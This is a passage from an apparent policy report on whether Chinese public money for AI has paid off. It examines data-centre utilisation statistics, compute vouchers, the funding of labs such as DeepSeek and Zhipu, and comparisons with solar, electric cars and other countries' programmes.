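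Chinese chipmaking is nevertheless advancing. A July 2026 teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor found that SMIC had fitted more circuits into the same space, but that the chip was still much less efficient than those of global competitors (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Another Global Times article, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma 2026), reports that the memory maker CXMT has begun mass production of its fifth generation of chips. Huawei expects its next AI processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The five-year plan of March 2026 still lists integrated circuits among the technologies that need "extraordinary measures", according to Boullenois and colleagues. The chip campaign has therefore reduced dependence on foreign suppliers. It has not closed the gap with the most advanced chipmakers,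 though it may yet do so.

### What the successes had in common

Solar panels and electric cars shared several conditions that AI may or may not meet.

| Condition | In solar panels and electric cars | AI meets it if |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can test the product | A meter shows what a panel produces, and drivers soon learn a car's range | Users or outside testers can measure what a subsidised model or data centre delivers |
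| Many rivals compete, and losers close | Most new carmakers failed, though cities still protect some brands | Governments stop funding firms that fall behind |
| Foreign customers choose it | Solar firms exported from the start; carmakers did so on a large scale only later | Users abroad pay a price that covers its cost |
| The technical path is known | Firms made an existing product better and cheaper | Firms know what to build and can buy the equipment |
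| Experience cuts costs, and others can learn from it | Battery costs fell 9.2 per cent per doubling; solar firms gained from their neighbours' innovations | Costs fall with output, and rivals can use what one firm discovers |

Meeting the conditions in the table does not guarantee success, and an industry can succeed without meeting all of them. Shipbuilding had products that buyers could test, many competing yards, foreign customers and a well-known technology, but its returns were poor, probably because yards learned little from one another. Battery makers succeeded while the government shielded them from foreign rivals. The protection came early enough for them to catch up, and it ended after three and a half years. With so few industries to compare, nobody can say which conditions were essential.

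The answer may also differ across parts of AI. A firm reproducing a capability that others have demonstrated follows a known path, much as the solar firms did. A firm trying to extend frontier capability does not know in advance which methods will work, so it is more like the chipmakers. The first condition is probably the hardest for safety spending to meet, because customers can test the code a model writes far more easily than the model's safety.

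## Has public money for AI bought computing power that anyone uses?

Compute is probably the easiest part of an AI subsidy campaign to check, because an inspector can count a data centre's processors and see from the logs how long they ran. Since 2023 Chinese local governments, state-owned companies and private investors have opened hundreds of centres for training and running AI models, and many of these centres have few customers. Estimates of the idle share range from under a third to four fifths, mostly because they measure different things.

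### A boom that began with ChatGPT

In 2022 Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a scheme to put data centres in the west of the country, where power is cheap, to serve customers on the coast. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based magazine, traces the rush into AI centres to the excitement after ChatGPT appeared late that year. By June 2024 a state-backed consultancy had counted more than 250 centres finished or under construction, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), and people in the industry were already warning of weak demand and unsuitable chips.

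According to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 of them were running by early 2025. The state invested 24.7 billion yuan in data centre projects in 2024, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to a Reuters report summarised by Developing Telecoms. More than 100 projects fell through that year because they could not cover their costs. Construction continued, and by June 2026 China had more than 500 AI centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026).

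Local officials had good reason to build because they need results within a single posting. 赛格大道 points out that their targets cover investment, racks and rated computing power, while the firms that run the centres care about hours sold and the cost of each answer a model gives. A centre can therefore meet all its targets on opening day without a customer. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. In their plans for 2026 to 2030, 119 cities name AI as an industry to develop, the same duplication that Fang and colleagues found in older industries.

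Local governments offered rent cuts, tax breaks and housing support, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen as a hub for the western scheme, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Study Times (2026), the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, reports that many places grabbed an "admission ticket" by taking land and resources first, then bought chips without working out who would use them. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, compares this to a property developer putting up a building and waiting for tenants. Subsidised land and power are worth having even if the processors never run. In the projects these accounts describe, owners left finding customers until last, though this doesn't prove that they never meant to sell compute.

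### Eighty per cent idle or 71 per cent full?

The most widely repeated figure, that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, has the weakest basis. The journalist Caiwei Chen reported it in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 and attributed it to Chinese news outlets, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). In 2026 a JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, objected that data centres include web hosting, ordinary cloud services and supercomputers, which have little to do with AI centres. The two figures probably share an origin, in which case a claim about new AI capacity became a claim about all of China's data centres.

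Reuters reported in July 2025 that use was "as low as" 20 to 30 per cent, so the figure describes the emptiest centres and is not a national average.

Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud said at a conference in Shanghai in 2026 that AI centres in China used their processors at less than 30 per cent on average. According to the article *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), by the technology blog 科技四少, Zhang multiplied 0.6, for the speed processors reach compared with their specifications, by 0.5, for how fully loaded they are. By this calculation, half the capacity is idle, not 70 per cent. The rest of the shortfall comes from working processors running below their rated speed, which happens to some extent in well-run centres too. The research institute of Inspur, a large server maker, also arrived at about 30 per cent.

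The most precise estimate of the utilisation rate, 36.8 per cent, comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute attached to the industry ministry. It estimates that in 2025 AI centres could supply 3.8 billion card-hours, and that users took 1.4 billion. A card-hour is one processor available for one hour. Newspapers now quote 36.8 per cent as the national rate, but the CAICT figure probably leaves out much of the national stock, perhaps including processors that big companies keep for themselves. One processor supplies 8,760 card-hours in a year, so 3.8 billion is the capacity of only about 434,000 processors. According to 赛格大道, SMIC's most advanced lines alone can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year.

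The industry ministry's figure looks much better. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that the "utilization rate" of computing facilities was 71.4 per cent at the end of June 2026. The Chinese account of the same press conference, IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), uses the term 上架率, which means rack occupancy, the share of racks with equipment in them. A rack counts as occupied even if its servers are switched off. The figure also covers every kind of computing facility.

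A centre can therefore have high occupancy and low processor use. Suppose a centre has 1,000 racks, and 714 of them hold servers. If those servers match Zhang's averages, they are half loaded and run at 60 per cent of rated speed. The centre is then 71 per cent full but delivers only as much computing as 214 fully used racks, or 21 per cent of its capacity. Guancha cites a worse case, a centre with about 1,000 processors in a western city. Fewer than half of its racks held equipment, the installed servers ran at under 30 per cent, and it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate.

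| Figure | What it measures | First known source |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% occupied | Racks with equipment in them, in all computing facilities, June 2026 | Industry ministry |
| 36.8% used | Card-hours used as a share of card-hours supplied, 2025 | CAICT |
| About 30% used | Average use of AI centres | Inspur's research institute |
| Under 30% used | Load multiplied by speed relative to specification | Zhang Jin, Tencent Cloud |
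| 20–30% used | The emptiest data centres, mid-2025 | Reuters |
| Up to 80% unused | Newly built compute, early 2025 | Chinese press, through MIT Technology Review |

According to The Strategist, Beijing requires data centres to reach at least 60 per cent utilisation and wants no new large ones in cities where existing centres run below 50 per cent. China as a whole has passed the 60 per cent target by rack occupancy, but has reached only about half of it by processor use. If inspectors accept rack occupancy as the measure, a city can comply by buying more servers.

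### Empty halls beside a shortage

The idle centres exist alongside a shortage. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly any cards in the company's cloud servers were idle. Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, reports that one leading model company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of capacity. Chinese investors account for a third of the $49 billion going into data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. Some firms go abroad for chips they can't easily buy at home, and an empty data centre in Gansu would not supply those chips.

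Part of the trouble is location. Training a model takes weeks and can happen almost anywhere, so it can be done at remote sites with cheap power. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, often requires a quick reply. Demand has shifted towards inference since many of these centres were planned. 郭 writes that data from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while some services need a delay of about 5 milliseconds. By the estimates 郭 cites, western China has 32.6 per cent of China's AI compute and 11 per cent of the demand, while the east has 55.9 per cent of the compute and 74 per cent of the demand.

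The chips matter at least as much. Study Times says that local state companies bought mid-range and low-end processors that cannot keep up with the growth of large models. According to 郭, centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend processors are nearly full, while most of those with smaller brands stand idle. Developers write their software for particular chips, usually with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and moving a model to another brand takes a lot of engineering. If a start-up needed 2 million yuan of compute a year and had to spend 3 million to adapt its software, switching to an idle centre would leave it 1 million yuan worse off in the first year, even if the centre charged nothing.

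Operators can't easily combine the leftover chips either. Guancha notes that 1,000 processors with poor connections may do less work than 200 in a well-tuned cluster. The industry ministry (MIIT) has offered support to firms that solve this, and its *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) set targets for 2026 that include managing at least five separate centres as one system and raising chip use in large mixed clusters by at least half. 郭 reports that the national network had connected 578 pools of compute by October 2026, but that work spread across different makes of chip still loses a lot of efficiency. Some of the hardware can be recovered. Economic Daily describes projects where use rose above 80 per cent after the original manufacturer sent engineers to tune the system.

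State ownership does not explain which centres are empty. 郭 divides the market into four groups: the three state telecoms carriers, public cloud companies, independent providers and local state platforms. The carriers have 28 per cent of the market and make money; China Mobile's revenue from AI computing rose 130 per cent in the first half of 2026. Public cloud companies have 25 per cent and are becoming profitable. Independent providers have 22 per cent; a few are very successful and many lose money. The idle capacity is concentrated in the local state platforms and the weaker independents. The carriers are also state-owned, but they already had customers and technical staff.

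### Beijing's warnings and Beijing's plans

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained to officials that every project seemed to involve AI, computing power or electric vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" (The Strategist). That month the state planner was reviewing data centres nationwide, and the government wanted to sell the surplus computing power through a state-run cloud service, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025).

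Capacity kept growing. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, and the ministry's figure for June 2026 was 2.185 million, a rise of 37 per cent in six months. (One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) On 16 October 2026 Xi returned to the subject while visiting computing centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, quotes state media as reporting that his greatest worry was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then scatters. He also criticised places that compete blindly and ignore their own conditions.

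Ulanqab suits data centres because it has cheap power and a cool climate and is near Beijing. But the city has fewer than 2 million people and plans nearly 90 data centres. 赛格大道 reports that the city's capacity has grown more than tenfold, from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 in June 2026. The first number counts only running centres and the second includes planned ones, so most of the added capacity may not exist yet.

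The government is planning to build much more. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centres over five years, with domestic chips making up at least 80 per cent. The research firm Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had announced the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025, as the investment they expected from a wider data infrastructure programme. The figure is therefore a forecast, not a state budget, and may include companies' own money.

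The plan also serves other aims. A guaranteed share for domestic chips gives their makers sales and practice, but leaves data centres with chips that are harder to use. To partly compensate, local governments began in November 2025 to cut power bills by up to half for centres that use domestic chips. Damien Ma argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) that Beijing also wants the centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power. That aim favours Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grids waste the most, over places close to users.

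### Compute vouchers

Since 2023 cities have also subsidised the firms that use compute, with vouchers that pay part of the bill for renting processors. Beijing's city government pays up to 30 per cent of the bill from a budget of 100 million yuan a year, and Shenzhen's pays up to 50 per cent from 500 million, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). At those maximum rates the two budgets would support about 1.3 billion yuan of rentals a year, a tiny fraction of what China spends on data centres.

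Economic Daily recommends giving vouchers to users rather than grants to builders, because users will spend them only on compute that works for them. This is like paying solar firms for electricity instead of panels. But richer cities offer better terms, so vouchers increase demand most where good compute is already scarce. They also don't increase use if a firm would have rented the same processors anyway.

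Paying for use does not rule out cheating. In a hypothetical case, an owner of idle processors bills a friendly firm for 1 million yuan of compute. The city pays half through a voucher, and the owner secretly refunds the firm's half. The processors run meaningless jobs, so the usage logs are genuine, and the owner earns 500,000 yuan minus the cost of electricity. This fraud is most attractive in a glut, when the processors would otherwise earn nothing. A mileage subsidy for buses has the same weakness, because an owner can collect it by driving an empty bus.

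Even honest subsidies may not repay their cost. Qian and colleagues built a model in which one company owns a large AI model and two others adapt it for their customers, as legal software firms do. Each of the two firms prepares data and pays the owner to train the model further on it (fine-tuning). Using V units of data costs the owner c_F·V² in compute and the firm c_V·V² in preparation, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The government pays a share x of the compute cost. The owner then lowers its fine-tuning price and the firms use more data, which improves their products.

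Customers always gain from the subsidy. Qian and colleagues measure this gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay, and compare it with what the government spends. The gain can cover the spending only when c_F + 2c_V is below a certain level, where c_V is the cost of preparing data. Above that level, firms add little data even with the subsidy, so the public pays for much compute that firms would have used anyway.

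If the two firms do not compete for each other's customers and the model's quality before fine-tuning is zero, the limit on c_F + 2c_V is 1.

| c_F | c_V | Share of compute the state pays | Cost to the state | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.083 | 0.057 |

In the first row, customers gain 1.15 yuan for each yuan of subsidy. Doubling the subsidy rate turns the gain into a small loss, because the owner cuts its price so far that firms use data worth less than the compute needed to use it. In the third row, compute costs three times as much, and customers gain only 0.69 yuan for each yuan of subsidy.

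Comparing customers' gain with the state's cost leaves out the three companies' profits, which the subsidy can also raise in the model, so a subsidy that fails this test could still benefit the country. The model also assumes that every processor the state pays for does useful work. Running the unused processors in China's idle centres costs little, which favours vouchers. But adapting software to an unfamiliar chip is an expense for the user, much like preparing data, and in the model the user's costs count twice as heavily.

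### Could demand fill the empty centres?

Defenders of the boom can point to a steep rise in use. China's AI models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 (a token is a word or part of a word) and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, roughly a 1,400-fold increase. 科技四少 reports that leading compute providers keep 90 to 95 per cent of their capacity busy, and that one has orders booked until 2028. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres building by building, accepts that vacancy is high and that developers compete hard on price, but finds that AI centres are filling remarkably fast. On this view, the campaign built capacity too early, as solar firms did, and demand is catching up.

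The reply is persuasive for buildings and power connections, which last for decades and can take new equipment, but weaker for processors. 科技四少 writes that a new generation of chips now arrives every 12 months and that equipment may lose its value in under two years, before most centres have recovered their costs. 郭 gives the contrary example of certain high-end cards that the market values at 70 per cent of their original price after five years. Both claims may be true, since the cards that keep their value are the ones in high demand. A mid-range chip that had no users in 2024 is unlikely to attract them in 2027.

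The available figures don't show how far demand has caught up with capacity. CAICT's estimate covers 2025, while the token count runs to March 2026, so some idle centres may since have found customers. In October and November 2026, 郭 and Economic Daily still named local state platforms among the main holders of idle capacity, but both quoted the 2025 figure of 36.8 per cent as the national rate. Small western operators need to use about 70 per cent of their capacity to break even, by 科技四少's figures, and many use far less. Study Times warns that local state companies could carry the resulting losses and debts for years.

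### How much of the spending is private

Most of the money now going into Chinese AI infrastructure seems to come from companies that need the compute themselves. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, expects investment to double to 932 billion yuan in 2026 and exceed 1.2 trillion in 2027. The report covers 13 firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the three state carriers. The total apparently also includes ByteDance, TikTok's owner, because Rhodium names it as the largest contributor to growth in 2026.

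Rhodium's summary does not divide the total into state and private money, but company spending allows a rough split. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 416 billion a year at that pace. Everlyn and colleagues call ByteDance the largest spender of all, so it must invest at least the average of the other three, or about 139 billion. The four companies' investment then comes to 555 billion, or 60 per cent of Rhodium's total. Some of it pays for things other than AI, which would lower the share, but the companies' spending is also accelerating.

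Public spending is harder to add up. The 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024 is about a twentieth of the 459 billion that Rhodium's growth rate implies for 2025, but it probably omits cheap land, discounted power and much of what local state companies spent. At the other extreme, 科技四少 counts 128 projects in the first quarter of 2025 with a combined investment of more than 430 billion yuan, most of which must still have been planned rather than spent.

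Private companies can claim the power discounts, and their cloud businesses can earn money from vouchers. Ma suggests that large technology firms may rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, which would explain why they have invested so little by American standards. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it, while state carriers own a third of the national total. Private companies may therefore be using some of the capacity that the state paid for.

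But subsidies can hardly be the main reason for the private spending, because the companies themselves are paying heavily for it. The combined free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Rhodium finds that Chinese AI firms raise most of their outside money by selling shares and borrowing from banks, and that further growth will probably depend on the stock market. If share prices fall before revenue arrives, private companies could also be left with data centres they cannot fill.

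## Has public money produced frontier models?

China's big technology companies pay for most of their own compute, and private investors paid for most of the work that brought the strongest Chinese AI models close to the American ones. State investors mostly bought in later, so the government can easily get credit for success that came before its investment.

### From 130 models to a handful

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By mid-2023, months after ChatGPT appeared, Wang counted at least 130 in China, about 40 per cent of the world's total. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance built their own, as did start-ups such as Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan, and dozens of smaller firms released nearly identical products. Chinese commentators called the competition the Hundred Model War. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called it "a significant waste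 of resources", above all of computing power, though Li also stood to gain from having fewer rivals.

Wang treats the rush as an example of capital crowding into whatever Beijing favours, but that is probably only part of the explanation. ChatGPT set off the race, and the largest entrants had their own money and reasons to join.

Many of the firms have since closed, changed their business or raised money at a lower valuation. Caixin (2025) reports that several of the best-known start-ups stopped building general-purpose models because costs kept rising. By 2026 the leading start-ups had narrowed to five, which Global Neighbours lists as DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. They compete with the big technology companies' models. Wang reports that the contest cut the price developers pay to use a model by more than 90 per cent, which helped drive the steep rise in use.

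### Who paid for the survivors

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that foreign commentators mention most often, took no outside money until June 2026. Until then, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng also owns, paid for everything from its own balance sheet, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The model that made DeepSeek famous came out in early 2025, more than a year before any state fund bought a share in the company.

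In May 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek's first outside funding had come from the Chinese government, with the Big Fund, the national chip fund, as lead investor. But *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, by Jiang and Chen, reports that when the deal closed in June, Liang was the largest investor and the Big Fund did not lead. Of about 50 billion yuan, Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and the national AI fund 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The state therefore supplied about 2 per cent of the money. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives a valuation of just over 350 billion yuan, taken from a regulatory filing. At that valuation, 1 billion yuan buys a little under 0.3 per cent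 of the company.

A second, much larger round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan, of which state capital supplied 27 per cent, or about 28 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. China Mobile, a state carrier, was among the biggest contributors (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). State money may well shape DeepSeek's future work, but it cannot explain the work completed before the round.

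WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) used Chinese company records to identify the shareholders of all five start-ups and the people or public bodies behind each fund. None of the five began as a state-owned company, and Tencent has invested in every one.

| Developer | Main private backers | Known state investors | Government share, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder; Tencent and CATL from June 2026 | National AI fund, June 2026; state carriers and others, October 2026 | 0.28%, before the second round |
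| Moonshot | Its founder, Alibaba, Tencent, venture firms | Beijing and Shanghai funds and China Mobile, 2026 | 18.1% of the Chinese operating company |
| StepFun | Tencent, venture firms | Shanghai state investors and China Life, January 2026 | Not yet on the register |
| MiniMax | Alibaba, Tencent, venture firms | None that WireScreen lists | No figure |
| Zhipu | Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan, venture firms | Funds from five cities, 2025 | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

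No government body appears in Moonshot's share register, but WireScreen found 18 behind the funds and partnerships listed there. The largest, with 7.4 per cent, is the national pension fund, which invests to pay pensions, so not all of the state's 18.1 per cent stake reflects industrial policy. That figure covers only the Chinese operating company. Foreign venture investors usually hold their shares in a parent company registered abroad, which files nothing in China, so the state's share of the whole group could be lower.

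Zhipu is the best case for crediting the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and raised its early money from Chinese technology companies, venture firms and the investment arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. In the first seven months of 2025 it raised 3 billion yuan more, all from funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. Caixin reports that Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of that year, on revenue of 191 million. The cities' money was enough to cover that loss and helped the company reach its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, which raised another HK$4.35 billion (RTHK (2026)).

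The cities' investment in Zhipu looked excellent for a while. The company's value rose from about $5.6 billion in July 2025 to $95 billion in June 2026, though it has since fallen a long way. Nobody knows whether private investors would have stepped in if the cities had not, but private venture capital was scarce in China at the time, which makes it more likely that the public money mattered. Zhipu already had a working model and well-known backers by then, so the cities helped a strong firm survive rather than discovering it.

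Share registers don't record other public help a lab may receive, such as lower taxes, subsidised compute or staff trained at public universities. WireScreen counts 52 leaders of Chinese AI, of whom 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at the laboratory the company opened in Beijing in 1998. Five of the 52 work at Tsinghua. The skills behind these models therefore came partly from Chinese public education and partly from an American company's research budget, and neither had much to do with the AI campaign that began in 2017.

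### About seven months behind

Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in August in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses an Epoch index that combines more than 50 tests and puts the lag since 2023 at between 3 and 14 months. Every model that advanced the frontier in that period came from the United States.

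Stanford University's AI Index gives a gap of 2.7 per cent between American and Chinese scores in March 2026. Epoch measures how long Chinese developers take to match a result, so both figures can be right. Lee, in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, compares the 2.7 per cent gap with private AI investment in 2025, which was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. From these figures alone, China appears to have achieved nearly the same result with about a twenty-third of the private investment.

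Public money probably hasn't produced frontier models. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, repeats the AI Index's warning that private investment figures are not comparable with state-backed finance, and much Chinese capital comes from the state. The gap between the data centre budgets of big American and Chinese companies is smaller than the gap in private investment, at about ten to one in 2025 by Goujon and colleagues' count. Chinese developers have also saved compute with better designs. Some have rented chips abroad, smuggled them, or used distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation lets a developer match an existing level of ability without paying the full cost of reaching it first.

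DeepSeek's Liang told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States comes mainly from compute, and that shortages of talent and weaker applications follow from it. Public money can do little about this while export controls last. TMTPost reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips now costs about 19 million yuan in China, more than five times its price in most countries. If DeepSeek had spent its entire October round on these servers, it would have got about 44,000 chips, compared with more than 220,000 elsewhere.

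### What studies of state support found

Economists have studied state support for Chinese AI firms, though mostly firms that predate language models. Some of the earliest support came through government purchasing. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines facial recognition companies that won police contracts. These contracts give companies access to surveillance video, and they can use what their software learns from it to improve products for shops or banks.

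The researchers compared contract winners with one another, because the police may choose better firms, which would bias a comparison with firms that had no contracts. They estimated how much video each agency could collect and tracked firms' software output before and after they won data-rich or data-poor contracts. Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. Payment and prestige cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups had won government work. However, agencies with many cameras might still have picked more promising firms.

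This result probably doesn't carry over well to language models. Police forces hold video that private companies can't get, whereas much of the text that language models learn from is public. Governments hold some valuable text, such as medical and court records, and giving developers access to it might help more than cash.

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, studied guidance funds. They traced money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds to the firms that received it, and found that the state had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They then compared the number of software products these firms had produced with the number produced by firms that private venture funds had chosen.

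Private funds picked firms that had already made about three times as much software as the firms state funds picked. After the investment, the state-backed firms' output grew faster, by about 500 per cent by the end of 2023, but the private-backed firms were still ahead in the study's cumulative totals. A firm that grows faster from a smaller base can still fall further behind. For example, a state-backed firm that starts with 10 products and grows 500 per cent ends with 60, while a private-backed firm that starts with 30 and grows 400 per cent ends with 150.

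Of the 4,115 firms with both state and private investors, about 71 per cent got state money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund bought shares in the firm directly than when the money came through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors were responding to the government's choice of firm as well as to its money. That choice may be a sign that the firm is good, or that officials will look after it. The researchers doubt that local favouritism is the main explanation, but they don't rule out that investors valued the connections.

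Two features of the data could make the state's record look better than it is. The study counts software without measuring its quality, and a firm can split one product into several. It also counts 1.4 million AI firms by searching company registrations for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", which a company hoping for a subsidy has a reason to add. Wang cites roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved in the past two years, equal to only about 6 per cent of the study's count.

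Beraja and colleagues say that economists need more evidence before judging whether the returns justify the cost. A later study, *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation*, also found that government venture capital increased AI innovation among Chinese start-ups. The effect was weaker in regions with more corruption and stronger in the late 2010s. The study used the number of government funds in each region to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firms. This method works only if regions with many funds do not favour AI start-ups in other ways.

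These findings are more favourable to state subsidies than those of Branstetter and colleagues, who found that subsidised listed firms later had slower productivity growth. The difference may arise because start-ups short of cash can make better use of it than listed companies can. It may also arise from what the studies measured, since a firm can produce more software without becoming more efficient. None of the studies covers the development of frontier models.

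### Public money outside China

The United States has produced every frontier-setting model since 2023, and private investors paid for nearly all of the recent work. Lee reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Brookings counted about $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts up to March 2026. The government is mostly a customer in these contracts, but it has also funded academic research. Beraja, Peng and colleagues put federal spending on AI-related research at around $6 billion over the Biden administration's first two years.

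The US government recently went further and took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that similar stakes in AI firms would distort competition. A firm with the government on its board could press for rules that keep rivals out, and customers might choose an AI supplier for its political connections instead of its quality. China's experience suggests that private investors would do the same, since investors there followed the firms that officials had picked.

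Other governments fund domestic AI partly to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies, an aim officials call AI sovereignty. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several of these programmes. The European Union is setting up AI Factories around its shared supercomputers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs HUMAIN, a company meant to build everything from data centres to models. India's mission has a budget of more than 103 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion, for compute, models and education together. DeepSeek raised about fourteen times as much in October. The list also includes Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project, but its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, so that sum does not measure public spending.

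Goujon and colleagues add that Japan and South Korea are also planning large data centres at home. Much of this money buys compute, which may go unused, as it has in China's empty centres. The results for models have been modest so far. In 2025 the United States released 45 of the models that Epoch AI considers notable and China released 31, while every other country released fewer than ten. Chinese developers accounted for 41 per cent of downloads of freely available models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and American developers for 31 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent was split between developers in all other countries and international and unaffiliated groups.

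Therefore, no programme outside the two countries has paid for a model that set the frontier. Setting the frontier is a harsh test for budgets of this size, and some governments want something else, such as a good assistant in the national language or researchers who know how to train a model. Download figures are a poor measure of either aim, and they cannot show how any single country's programme has done.

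### When a national model starts from a foreign one

A government that wants its own model can start from an existing one. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so anyone can download these models, run them on their own servers and train them further on their own data. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

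Downloadable models have advantages for a country worried about dependence on foreign AI, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that others already have. Goujon and colleagues report that calls for sovereign AI grew in 2026 after American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users.

Whether building on a foreign open model is a problem depends on what the government offered to pay for. Suppose training a model from scratch costs $100 million, adapting a foreign open model costs $10 million, and a ministry pays half of either. If the ministry wants a useful assistant for public offices, adapting is the better choice. It costs taxpayers $5 million instead of $50 million, and the result may be better because the foreign developer has already spent far more on training than the ministry could.

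Suppose the ministry pays only for models trained domestically from scratch, because it wants engineers to learn how. A firm that adapts a foreign model and reports the $10 million it spent as original training is relabeling real work that the rule doesn't cover. If the firm also invents the other $90 million, it commits fraud. Reporting the same adapted model could be legitimate under a different rule, so the ministry has to specify which parts must be made domestically: the weights, the design, the data or the code.

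A funder can check some of this. Light adaptation leaves a model's weights close to the original's, so an expert with both files can compare them. Distillation is harder to spot because the new model has its own weights, even if it learned much of its ability from a foreign model's answers. Chinese models raise the same difficulty. Goujon and colleagues conclude that without better records of who is distilling American models, nobody can say how much of China's progress depends on them.

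### Do language models meet the solar conditions?

China's solar and electric car industries shared several conditions that language models meet only in part. One is that buyers can test the product, which is true of language models at least for ordinary work. A company can send the same task to several models, compare the answers and switch, and many companies already use several at once. Officials choosing firms usually lack this check on quality.

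Competition was also fierce, and most of the losers dropped out. Losing firms may be less likely to drop out in the next stage. State investors are now concentrating on a few firms, which China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation’s top AI startups* presents as a step towards technological self-sufficiency. A city that owns shares in a struggling developer has the same reasons to keep it in business as a city with a failing car plant, though there are fewer jobs to protect.

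Chinese models are popular abroad, but few foreign customers pay enough for them. Wang notes that in February 2026 Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models. But a model's developer earns nothing directly from free downloads, whereas solar firms' foreign customers paid for every panel. China's largest cloud companies still make 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Lee cites.

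Chinese developers catching up with American models are following a known technical path, as the solar firms did, but unlike those firms they cannot freely buy the best equipment.

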